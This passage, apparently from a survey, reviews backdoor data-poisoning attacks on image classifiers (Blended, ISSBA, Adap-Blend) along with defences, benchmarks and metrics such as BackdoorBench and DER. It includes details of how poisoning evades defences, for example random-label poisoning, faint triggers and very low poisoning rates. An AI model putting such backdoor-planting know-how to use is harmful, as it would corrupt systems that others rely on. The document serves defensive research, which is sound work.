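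$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x) - \min H_t}{\max H_t - \min H_t}$$

Training begins with a ten-epoch warm-up, which is used to set the size of the coreset. The method averages the rescaled entropy of the images that the network labels correctly and counts how many images exceed that average. Including images that the network labels incorrectly in the average made the coreset too small on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 38.5% instead of 61.1%.

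Selection takes another 40 epochs. In each one, the network trains on all the data, then on the images it is less certain about, with their labels blurred. With ten classes, a blurred label gives 19% to the image's own class and 9% to each of the others. This makes the network less sure of difficult images, most of which are clean, and so widens the gap in certainty between them and the poisoned ones. At the end of each epoch, the method records every image's entropy. After the last epoch, it keeps the images with the highest average entropy and trains a new network on them.

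On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, the coreset held about 54% of the images under both Blended and ISSBA, and on average none of them were poisoned (to two decimal places). At a 1% poisoning rate, the coreset was more likely to include a few poisoned images, but the ASR stayed below 5%.

### Results on Blended and ISSBA

Zhao and Wressnegger compared the two methods with ABL and three other defences that need no clean reference data. DBD first learns image features without the labels, so that it cannot link the trigger to the target. CBD briefly trains a backdoored network, then trains a second one to be as independent of the first as possible. V&B uses a backdoored network to pick out suspicious images and trains a clean network on the rest.

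Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent. The poisoning rate was 5%. Blended used α = 0.1, with a Hello Kitty image as the trigger on the first two data sets and random noise on Tiny ImageNet. GTSRB is a data set of German traffic signs. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 95% in every case.

| Data and attack | Undefended accuracy | ABL | DBD | CBD | V&B | HARVEY | Entropy coreset |
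|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.5 | 88.3 / 35.0 | 93.1 / 7.3 | 89.4 / 47.2 | 94.1 / 0.9 | 94.1 / 0.9 | 94.6 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 94.5 | 87.5 / 1.0 | 92.5 / 10.9 | 93.0 / 83.1 | 93.9 / 0.6 | 93.4 / 1.3 | 94.7 / 1.2 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 98.1 | 91.3 / 95.0 | 93.0 / 99.7 | 86.3 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB, ISSBA | 98.0 | 88.8 / 99.9 | 92.7 / 99.5 | 76.9 / 44.7 | 91.6 / 78.7 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.9 / 0.0 |
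| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 61.4 | 38.4 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 99.9 | 49.1 / 16.5 | 61.8 / 2.4 | 61.3 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 61.3 | 35.4 / 0.1 | 51.0 / 96.8 | 44.9 / 0.5 | 58.0 / 14.3 | 58.0 / 0.4 | 58.0 / 0.3 |

ISSBA's changing pattern gave it no consistent advantage over Blended, and the data set mattered more. On traffic signs, ABL and DBD left ISSBA's ASR close to 100%, and CBD and V&B lowered it only in some runs, while HARVEY and the entropy coreset brought it to about zero. Yet ABL almost eliminated ISSBA on the other two data sets. A likely reason for the difference is that traffic signs are easy to classify, so many clean images reach a very low loss as early as the poisoned ones.

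ABL's zeros on Tiny ImageNet are not much of a success, since the network also lost more than a third of its accuracy.

The researchers who ran the comparison developed both winning methods, and they ran the competing defences at default or fixed settings. But that does not explain all of the failures. In the HARVEY paper, ABL still left Blended with an ASR of 97.70% on traffic signs, even with the best threshold chosen for each attack.

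Zhao and Wressnegger also tested attacks designed to defeat the coreset. When the attacker poisoned the images that are hardest for a network, the ASR after the defence was 1.80% for Blended and 1.27% for ISSBA. Giving some of the poisoned images random labels, which makes the trigger harder to learn, was more effective. With half of them randomly labelled, the ASR after the defence rose to 9.74% for Blended and 18.65% for ISSBA. But this gain was modest, and the random labels made both attacks much weaker when there was no defence, reducing their ASR to about 65%.

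### Poisoned images need not form a separate group

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SCAn all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images with the same label form distinct groups in the network's internal features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* by showing that Adap-Blend, a Blended attack that uses cover samples, can work even though its poisoned images mix with clean ones in feature space.

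Adap-Blend was also difficult to stop with defences that rely on learning speed. Zhao and Wressnegger cut the trigger picture into 16 pieces, used about half of them in each training image at an opacity of 0.15, and tested with an opacity of 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was still 96.0% after V&B, 75.4% after HARVEY and 62.4% after ABL, but DBD reduced it to 6.1% and the entropy coreset to 5.7%. On traffic signs the ASR was 96.7% after HARVEY and 80.3% after DBD, but only 0.2% after ABL. Zhao and Wressnegger do not explain why ABL worked against Adap-Blend on traffic signs when it had failed there against both ordinary Blended and ISSBA.

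These results show that poisoned images do not always stand apart from clean ones, but a defense may still be able to separate them. PSBD, for example, found nearly all of Adap-Blend's poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Separation also depends on which network computes the features. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained a shallow and a deep branch on BadNets images for one epoch, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the shallow branch but were scattered in the deep branch, often near their true classes.

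### Finding a blended trigger by its effect on the pixels

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, use a property of the image itself. If an attacker blends the same value $k$ into one pixel of many images, the pixel's variance across those images shrinks:

$$\text{Var}(\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x) = (1-\alpha)^2\,\text{Var}(x)$$

An opaque patch reduces the variance to zero. At α = 0.5 a quarter of it remains, and at α = 0.1 about 81%. Pixels that vary unusually little among suspicious images may therefore belong to the trigger. The defence works as follows:

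1. Train a deliberately simple network, with one or two convolutional layers. It should learn an easy trigger but recognise real objects poorly. For each class, take the 20 correctly predicted images about which it is most confident.
2. Find the pixel that most affects the network's decision on those 20 images. If its importance has a different statistical distribution in images from the same class with low confidence, treat the class as possibly poisoned.
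3. Keep the pixels that both affect the decision strongly and vary little among the 20 images. The average of the 20 images at those pixels is the candidate trigger.
4. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes. Discard it if the simple network does not assign enough of them to the suspected class.
5. Train a small detector to recognise the candidate at random opacities, and run it over the whole training set.
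6. Remove the images it flags and train a clean network.

The defender can inspect the candidate pattern. In one example on Tiny ImageNet, with a white square blended in at α = 0.5, the recovered pattern had the wrong colours but marked the right pixels.

Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and measured detection by F1 score. The table gives averages over six triggers.

| α | This defence, CIFAR-10 | ABL, CIFAR-10 | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | This defence, Tiny ImageNet | ABL, Tiny ImageNet | SCAn, Tiny ImageNet |
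|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 83.1% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 84.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 92.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the method only matched SCAn, but SCAn also needed ten clean images per class. The good result at α = 0.1 probably has little to do with variance. A variance estimate from 20 images is typically off by about a third, so a 19% drop would be hard to see, and the result must have come mostly from the pixels' effect on the decision.

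The averages may not apply to the original Blended attack. Four of the six triggers were patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and only one, a large Hello Kitty, spanned the whole image. Such a trigger lowers the variance everywhere, which leaves less contrast between trigger and background.

F1 also does not measure whether the retrained network is free of the backdoor. If the detector with an F1 of 96.9% found 96.9% of the 5,000 poisoned images, about 155 would remain in the CIFAR-10 data. Guo, Pintor and colleagues needed roughly that many for a working patch backdoor.

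The method performs poorly when the attacker poisons every class with its own faint patch. In that setting, with α = 0.1, its F1 score was 56.2% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny ImageNet. It also covers only fixed triggers. Aseervatham and colleagues justify this by arguing that triggers that vary with the image require more of the attacker, such as control of the training algorithm. That is true of the Input-aware attack, but an attacker using ISSBA needs to control only the training data.

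### Trapping the backdoor in a branch

Zhu, Wang and colleagues leave the poisoned images in the data and try to control where the network learns the trigger. They found that a shallow branch learns the trigger first, so they train a short branch alongside the main network. The branch absorbs the backdoor and is removed after training.

The defence uses two measures to keep the backdoor out of the main network. The first concerns how the branches share the final prediction. If $E_m$ and $E_s$ are the entropies of the main and shallow branches' predictions for an image, the main branch gets the weight

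$$w_m = \frac{E_m}{E_m + E_s}$$

and the shallow branch gets the rest. When the shallow branch is confident, $E_s$ is small and the main branch has more influence. This gives the main branch a chance to learn the easy clean images that the shallow one picked up early. Fixed weights did worse. In a test with BadNets, equal weights removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 82.2%, while a split of 0.9 to 0.1 raised accuracy to 88.7% and left the ASR at 92.3%.

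The second measure adds losses that push the branches apart. They penalise similar features and similar predictions, steer each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and hold the shallow branch to its own earlier direction. For Blended, the ASR stayed above 97% in every test without the penalty on similar predictions and fell to 0.01% or less in every test with it. Defending against WaNet and the Input-aware attack required all the losses together.

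On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned by Blended, the complete defence lowered the ASR from 98.63% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy from 90.30% to 89.06%. In its own paper, HARVEY achieved similar results (0.99% and 89.40%) with the same type of network and poisoning rate. On unpoisoned data, the decoy branch lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhu, Wang and colleagues did not test ISSBA. They suspect that the branch takes longer to capture complex triggers, so ISSBA's trigger could be harder for a two-layer branch to capture.

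### Repairing a finished network

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean images, but this often fails. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that found plain fine-tuning largely ineffective; in one, the size of the weights changed little. Clean images don't contain the trigger, and the network already classifies them well, so training on them produces only small updates. Both studies proposed stronger versions of fine-tuning. One, FST, gives the last layer new random weights and penalises any return to the old ones. The other, FT-SAM, trains the network to stay accurate when its weights shift slightly, to move it away from the solution that contains the backdoor.

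Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) instead looks for neurons that are easily upset. Its designers changed the weights by small percentages, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones, and many of the errors were in favour of the attacker's target label. This suggests that the most sensitive neurons belong to the backdoor. ANP learns a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each filter. Leaving out the bias terms, the objective is

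$$\min_m \Big[\lambda L(m \odot w) + (1-\lambda)\max_{|\xi| \le \epsilon} L((m+\xi)\odot w)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images, ξ is the change to the weights $w$, ε limits its size, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst small change, which favours masks that turn down the sensitive filters. ANP then removes the filters with the lowest mask values. A later study found that it stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images.

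I-BAU changes the images instead of the weights. It searches for one pattern δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_w(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

I-BAU searches for a pattern δ to stand in for the unknown trigger, then trains the network to unlearn its response to that pattern, so the defender doesn't need to see the real trigger. Simply alternating between these two steps was unstable because the search seldom finds the best δ, so I-BAU corrects each weight update for how δ would change as the weights change. A single pattern suits Blended, which adds the same picture to every image it poisons. It is a poorer substitute for ISSBA's triggers, since on ImageNet a trigger made for one photograph seldom worked on others. SAU, a later method, computes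 a separate pattern for each image.

### Why Blended is harder to remove than BadNets

The table shows CIFAR-10 results. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ANP and SAU on ResNet-18, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested the other two methods on a smaller network. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy.

| Repair | Undefended accuracy | BadNets, accuracy / ASR after repair | Blended, accuracy / ASR after repair |
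|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | about 94.5% | 92.1% / 1.3% | 88.6% / 4.4% |
| SAU | about 94.5% | 93.0% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 1.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | about 90.4% | 87.2% / 5.6% | 86.9% / 7.0% |
| NAD | about 90.4% | 86.6% / 1.9% | 76.0% / 5.5% |

All four repairs left the Blended network less accurate than the BadNets one, and three of them also left more of the backdoor in place. The difference for Fine-Pruning is small enough to be chance, but the differences for ANP and NAD are not easy to attribute to chance.

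This is probably because Blended's trigger is a faint picture made of outlines and shades, which the network detects with neurons that it also needs for real objects. Detecting a small opaque patch takes fewer of these shared neurons. Pruning assumes that neurons divide into clean ones and backdoor ones. Dunnett and colleagues question this assumption, citing a study in which most filters reacted to the trigger at least a little and the filters did not fall into two groups. If clean and backdoor neurons overlap, removing the backdoor also removes some of the network's ordinary abilities. No experiment here isolates this cause, since the two triggers differ in size, opacity and content.

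Dunnett and colleagues found that most newer repair methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. They ran 122,236 experiments with 16 repair methods and eight attacks, including Blended and ISSBA, and gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class.

A low ASR after repair is also limited evidence that the repair worked. The network might stop classifying a triggered dog as an aeroplane but classify it as a cat instead, so Dunnett and colleagues also measure recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their correct label back. The ASR also covers only the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues found other patterns that produced the target label in a network with a Blended backdoor, so a repair that blocks the Hello Kitty trigger could leave some of those patterns working.

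## How the two attacks serve as standard tests, and what the scores mean

Anyone who proposes a defence has to test it on well-known attacks, often including Blended and ISSBA. Each group chooses its own data, networks and settings, so results from different papers are hard to compare. A benchmark fixes those choices for everyone, but its scores still depend on how its makers built each attack, trained the networks and defined the scoring formula.

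### Why researchers keep using both

Both attacks change only the data, so a researcher can prepare the poisoned images once and then train any network on them in the usual way. For Blended, this preparation only requires taking a weighted average of each image and a trigger picture. ISSBA needs an encoder that takes hours to train, but Li and colleagues published trained encoders, and BackdoorBench provides images that are already poisoned.

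Wu and colleagues included an attack in BackdoorBench only if it was either a classic or a recent method from a leading conference or journal, and was easy to implement and reproduce. They left out methods with so many steps or settings that results changed from run to run.

The two attacks also differ in whether the trigger is shared across samples. Wu and colleagues classify six of the 20 attacks in their benchmark, including ISSBA, as sample-specific. In the other five (BppAttack, Input-aware, LIRA, PoisonInk and WaNet), the attacker controls training. ISSBA is therefore the benchmark's only option for researchers who want to plant a sample-specific trigger through data alone.

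Baoyuan Wu, who directs the laboratory behind BackdoorBench, also co-wrote the ISSBA paper, and the laboratory hosts the original ISSBA code. That probably made the attack easier to include in the benchmark.

### What BackdoorBench contains

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because researchers often compared a new method with only a few earlier ones, on few networks and datasets. It has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, a public leaderboard, and poisoned datasets and backdoored networks to download. Its code repository lists only 16 attacks and 28 defences.

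A researcher first runs an attack script, which trains a network on poisoned data and saves the network and the images. A defence script then loads those files, so every defence can start from the same backdoored network. This removes one common source of unfair comparisons.

The published evaluation covers 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences, on four datasets and four network designs, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

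Most defences did well against BadNets, but most scored low against Blended on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that Blended, though an early attack, is still a strong baseline for testing defences. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets, so a good result on CIFAR-10 alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

In the benchmark's first version, from 2022, Blended's success rate without a defense varied less between datasets than that of any other attack tested, according to the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* by Wu, Chen and colleagues. BadNets' rate varied the most. This consistency is another reason to use Blended, because a weak result is less likely to mean that the attack itself failed on that dataset.

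"Strong" here means hard to remove. The benchmark's trigger is a full-size picture blended in at a ratio of 0.2, which people can usually see. The score doesn't measure visibility, so an attacker who needs to get past a human reviewer may have to use a fainter, less robust trigger.

### Settings that change the result

When a defence is used, poisoning more of the data can make an attack less successful. Wu and colleagues found that under fine-tuning and three related defences, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. They looked closely at an attack that keeps the correct labels. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network was already 99% accurate on the clean images used for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it was only 92% accurate, and fine-tuning changed its internal responses much more. Defences that filter the data mostly showed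 the opposite trend, because more poisoned images got past the filters at higher rates.

The choice of images to poison also matters, especially at low poisoning rates. Most researchers pick them at random, and Wu and colleagues note that the ASR can fluctuate widely across repeated runs of an attack. In tests that included Blended and ISSBA, they compared random choice with three rules based on how uncertain a clean network was about each image. Random choice and one of the rules generally beat the other two at a 1% poisoning rate, but all four methods usually performed about the same at 10%.

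The 2022 results all came from single runs with the same random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated some of the runs with five seeds, most trends held, but Neural Cleanse's results varied widely, as did ABL's against some attacks at low poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it first detects a backdoor, so the ASR either drops sharply or hardly changes. A leaderboard entry for such a defence may reflect only which of these outcomes occurred in a single run.

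They also did not tune each method for each test. They took settings from the original papers where they could, or searched for values that reproduced the published results, and then kept the settings fixed. They reasoned, sensibly, that a defender in practice cannot find the best settings for an unknown attack. But many defences are sensitive to these values. NAD, for example, could not reduce Blended's ASR without a strong setting for its main loss, and too strong a setting badly reduced clean accuracy.

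### The defence effectiveness rating

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines two changes in one number. If ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔAcc the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, then

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

The NAD result from Zhu, Wang and colleagues in the previous section can serve as an example. Before the repair, their Blended network had an ASR of 98.6% and a clean accuracy of 90.3%. Afterwards, the figures were 5.5% and 76.0%. The ASR fell by 0.931 and accuracy by 0.143, so

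$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.931 - 0.143 + 1}{2} = 0.894$$

A defence that kept all the accuracy but left the ASR at 19.8% would get the same score. Few users would consider the two results equally good. The first network makes more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as before, while the second still assigns the attacker's chosen label to about one in five images that contain the trigger.

The lower end of the scale can also mislead. A defence that does nothing scores a DER of 0.5. A defence that ruined the same network so completely that it gave every image one label other than the target would score 0.59, with an ASR of zero and clean accuracy of 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, ruining a network could score about 0.71, because an unpoisoned network of the benchmark's standard type is only 57.8% accurate and has less accuracy to lose.

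ABL came close to this case in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. It removed the Blended backdoor on Tiny ImageNet but lowered accuracy by 23 points, and its DER would still be at least 0.86.

Wu and colleagues also define a robust improvement rate, which uses the rise in recovery accuracy where DER uses the fall in ASR. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered images that are classified correctly. They found that correct labels were harder to recover on datasets with more classes. Most later papers in this report give only ASR and clean accuracy, which are enough to calculate DER but not the robust improvement rate.

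### One name, several attacks

A defence can pass one test called "Blended" and fail another because the trigger is different. The table compares five versions.

| Who used it | Trigger picture | Area covered | α in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hello Kitty or random noise | Whole face photograph | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues, in the ISSBA paper | Square pattern | 20 by 20 pixels out of 224 by 224 | 0.1 |
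| BackdoorBench | Hello Kitty | Whole image | 0.2 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Hello Kitty or random noise | Whole image | 0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Small patch | 3 by 3 pixels | 0.2 |

The two small patches are closer to BadNets than to the original attack, so results on them are weak evidence about the full-size version that later benchmarks use under the same name.

BackdoorBench's 2022 supplement specifies a Hello Kitty trigger and a blend ratio of 0.2 for the Blended attack. The documentation for *attack.Blended* lists separate blend ratios for training and test images but gives no default for either. The code therefore lets users train with a faint trigger and attack with a stronger one, as Chen and colleagues did. When researchers write only "we used BackdoorBench's Blended attack," readers are left to assume that both ratios were 0.2.

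ISSBA has also changed in benchmarks, which usually call it SSBA, and most of their users never run an encoder. According to its documentation page, BackdoorBench's *attack.SSBA* needs two files of images that already contain the trigger, one for training and one for testing. According to the repository, the attack scripts only train networks, because generating the images takes too long, and users can download the finished images instead. Papers that use these files share one set of poisoned images, so they are not independent tests of the attack.

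Those images are also smaller than the photographs Li and colleagues used, at 32 or 64 pixels wide instead of 224. BackdoorBench's files carry only one bit, whereas StegaStamp hides 100. An encoder that has to convey only one bit may write much the same pattern in every image, which would make the trigger less sample-specific. Running Li and colleagues' swap test on the benchmark's images would show whether this has happened.

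### What a defence costs a clean network

Benchmarks usually report how much clean accuracy a network loses when a defence removes its backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that the defence would cause some of this loss even in a network with no backdoor.

To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each backdoored network, with the same design, settings and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and ran the same defence on both. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. The twins needed some poisoned images because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Most had ten among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and a twin was used only if its ASR was below 5%.

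Blended failed that check. With ten blended images in the training set, the network gave the target label to 11% to 16% of triggered images, compared with 2% to 3% for a network trained without the trigger. The twin qualified as clean only after Xu and colleagues reduced the number of blended images to one.

Ten images are 0.02% of the training set. An attack that works about one time in seven would be useless to someone who needs it to work on the first attempt, but it could be enough for an attacker who can submit many photographs. The result also means that a data filter could miss only ten of several thousand blended images, an almost perfect detection rate, and still leave a measurable backdoor.

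With one-image twins for Blended, Xu and colleagues measured what each defence cost a practically clean CIFAR-10 network:

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost by the twin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 |
| NAD | 0.4 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.1 |
| SAU | 3.1 |
| ANP | 3.9 |
| I-BAU | 5.0 |
| ABL | 27.8 |

Someone who defends every downloaded network as a precaution would face roughly these downsides even if none had a backdoor. The table does not show that the methods with the smallest downsides can be ineffective. At a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD reduced the ASR to 5% or less in only one of 69 trials on Blended and three similar attacks. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that Blended is hard to remove.

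A defense can reduce a clean network's accuracy by more than the loss reported for the backdoored one. For BadNets, SAU reduced the backdoored network's accuracy by 1.4 points and its clean twin's by 2.7. The backdoored network had started about two points lower, so it had less accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues don't claim to know how much of a reported loss is due to removing the backdoor. Measuring that would require a clean network with the same starting accuracy, and the result would depend on how one lowered the clean network's accuracy.

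The number of points lost to ANP also depends on information that a real defender lacks. These runs used the pruning threshold that worked best on triggered test images. When the threshold was instead set by a rule that never used the ASR, the BadNets twin lost 6.4 points to ANP, up from 2.5.

### A training schedule that never takes effect

Xu and colleagues also found a fault that distorts comparisons between attacks. Training normally starts with large weight updates and shrinks them towards the end, which usually improves accuracy. BackdoorBench does this for most attacks, including Blended and ISSBA. For WaNet, BppAttack and Input-aware, the first reduction is set for epoch 100, but training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stops after 100 epochs, so the reduction never happens. The attacks' own code uses the same schedule for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs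 without changing the schedule.

The networks for these three attacks are therefore undertrained. On the leaderboard they had the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR data at poisoning rates up to 5%. Fine-tuning finishes their training and raises their accuracy, so a reader of the leaderboard could easily conclude that the defence had removed the backdoor and also improved the network.

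To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They used eleven random seeds for each combination and averaged the accuracy that the twins lost to fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. A negative value means the twin became more accurate.

| Twin | Update size | Accuracy before the defence | Average cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
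| WaNet, benchmark setting | Never reduced | 91.5% | −1.8 |
| WaNet, swapped | Gradually reduced | 94.2% | +0.8 |
| BadNets, benchmark setting | Gradually reduced | 93.7% | +0.5 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never reduced | 91.1% | −2.1 |

In 131 of 132 individual comparisons, whether there was a loss or a gain matched the schedule, so the schedule is almost certainly the cause. Blended followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the faulty schedule turned its loss of 2.8 points into a gain of 5.2.

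DER hides this problem because its formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero. This keeps the artificial gains from raising a score, but it also removes the negative numbers from which readers might have noticed the fault.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench. In two, the claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy depended on the undertrained networks. One of these reported an average accuracy of 91.70% after its defence and 91.34% without it. A single reader judged all the papers, so the count is approximate, but it suggests that the undertraining has misled few authors about their own methods.

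Rankings of defences on any one attack hardly changed, since every defence starts from the same network. The fault distorts comparisons between attacks more. It may affect Wu and colleagues' findings about sample-specific triggers, on the sharpness of the loss and on VGG19-BN, because each finding rests on ISSBA and two attacks with the faulty schedule. If Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's standard settings, some of the apparent effect of sample-specific triggers may come from incomplete training.

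### Errors on the leaderboard

A second check found mistakes that affect Blended and ISSBA directly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, noticed that for each of BadNets, Blended and ISSBA, the leaderboard gives exactly the same clean accuracy and ASR at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1% on Tiny ImageNet. These rates mean 100 and 1,000 poisoned images, so identical results at both rates for all three attacks are not credible. Keenan and colleagues call it a data entry error. Readers can't tell from the entries which rate the numbers belong to.

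They also could not reproduce the reported success rates for BadNets with the published files, and left it out of their evaluation. The download lacked files they needed to recreate the triggered images for Input-aware and one other attack.

Researchers often copy leaderboard results for older defences instead of rerunning the defences, so errors like these can spread to other papers. Keenan and colleagues copied leaderboard results for five of their seven comparisons. Their main results use a 5% poisoning rate, at which they report no duplicated entries.

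### Backdoors as known cases of abnormal processing

Keenan and colleagues use the two attacks to study mechanistic anomaly detection, the problem of detecting when a network reaches an answer by an unusual internal route, which is broader than backdoor defence. A network that labels a photograph "aeroplane" may have responded to wings or to a trigger, and the label alone does not show which. Backdoors make good test cases because the researcher knows which images contain the trigger.

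The method compares each new image with a trusted set of images that the network is known to process normally, to check whether the network's answers on both depend on the same weights. For example, slightly disturbing the weights that detect wings should raise the loss on real aeroplane images together. The loss on a dog image with a trigger should change differently, because the network's answer there depends on other weights.

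The procedure has three steps. First, the defender makes a long series of small random changes to the trained weights $w^*$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The last term is random noise, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The gradient term, computed on a batch of $m$ of the $n$ clean images, keeps the network accurate, and β controls how strongly it does so. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards their trained values. Without these two terms, the weights would drift until the network no longer resembled the one under test.

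Second, the defender records the loss on every trusted image and every test image after each change. The loss measures how far the network has moved from its original answer, so the defender doesn't need correct labels for the test images. Keenan and colleagues made 2,000 changes and discarded the first 250, leaving 1,750 losses for each image.

Third, the defender checks how closely each test image's list follows those of the trusted images. The version with the best average among those that check one image at a time uses the concordance correlation:

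$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each list, and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between the two lists. Unlike ordinary correlation, the measure falls if the lists differ in mean or variance. This helps because triggered images tend to have higher losses when the weights change. The defender averages the result over the trusted images of each class and keeps the highest average. A clean image should match at least one class, so a low score is suspicious.

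Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why this should work. A hidden backdoor must leave clean accuracy intact, so it should mostly use directions in which the weights can move without affecting the network's output on clean images. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature of the loss in full. They trained it on handwritten digits, planted a Blended backdoor using random noise at α = 0.2, and ranked the directions from the most sharply curved to the flattest. The first 208 directions covered 90% of the gradient energy of clean images, while it took the first 1,605 to cover the same share for triggered images. The quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was 1.15, so even this small example met the condition only narrowly.

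### What the average score hides

On BackdoorBench networks with 5% of the data poisoned, the method had an average DER of 0.93, and STRIP came second with 0.83. The average covers 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, after exclusions. A version that examines all the test images together, so it can group the triggered ones, reached 0.97.

The results for the two attacks are less uniform. The table compares both versions with three older defences.

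| Data and attack | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | ANP | New method, one image at a time | New method, all images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 0.791 | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 0.878 | 0.970 | 0.523 | 0.940 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-100, ISSBA | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.740 | 0.936 | 0.954 |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 0.503 | 0.973 | 0.635 | 0.860 | 0.997 |
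| Traffic signs, ISSBA | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.993 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 0.932 | 0.496 | 0.590 | 0.928 | 0.957 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.913 | 0.945 |

STRIP beat the new method's one-at-a-time version against ISSBA on all four datasets. The new method's lead comes from its results against other attacks, including Blended on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs.

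Neural Cleanse's results are more surprising, because it averaged 0.96 on ISSBA, which Li and colleagues designed to evade this kind of defence. It averaged only 0.73 on Blended, where it left the backdoor in place on two of the four datasets. These are mostly single runs of an unstable defence, so each number is uncertain, but high scores on ISSBA across all four datasets are hard to dismiss. The benchmark's one-bit images may share a pattern that the original attack did not have. Neural Cleanse also repairs a network by retraining it, which could remove the backdoor even if the pattern it found was only a rough substitute for the real trigger. Whatever the reason, success against the benchmark's ISSBA does not show that a defence can handle triggers that truly differ from image to image.

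The comparison is also somewhat generous to detectors, because Keenan and colleagues set the threshold for their method and for STRIP at whatever value gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which test images have triggers. The results for Neural Cleanse and ANP came from the leaderboard, with default settings, so part of the method's lead over these two defences may come from the choice of threshold. The comparison with STRIP is fairer because STRIP had the same advantage. However, Keenan and colleagues counted every rejected clean image as an error, so a detector could not improve its score by rejecting difficult images.

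At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best one-at-a-time version averaged a DER of only 0.63, and the best older defence averaged 0.59. Doing nothing gives a DER of 0.5. These low scores partly reflect backdoors that never worked well, because a weak attack leaves little ASR for a defence to remove.

The new method is slower than STRIP, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor compared with 0.003. Cutting the number of weight changes to 250 would reduce this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss in accuracy. The method also needs trusted images. In a test on Blended, 50 were enough for good detection. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the chance that the method ranked a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one fell from 97% to 91%.

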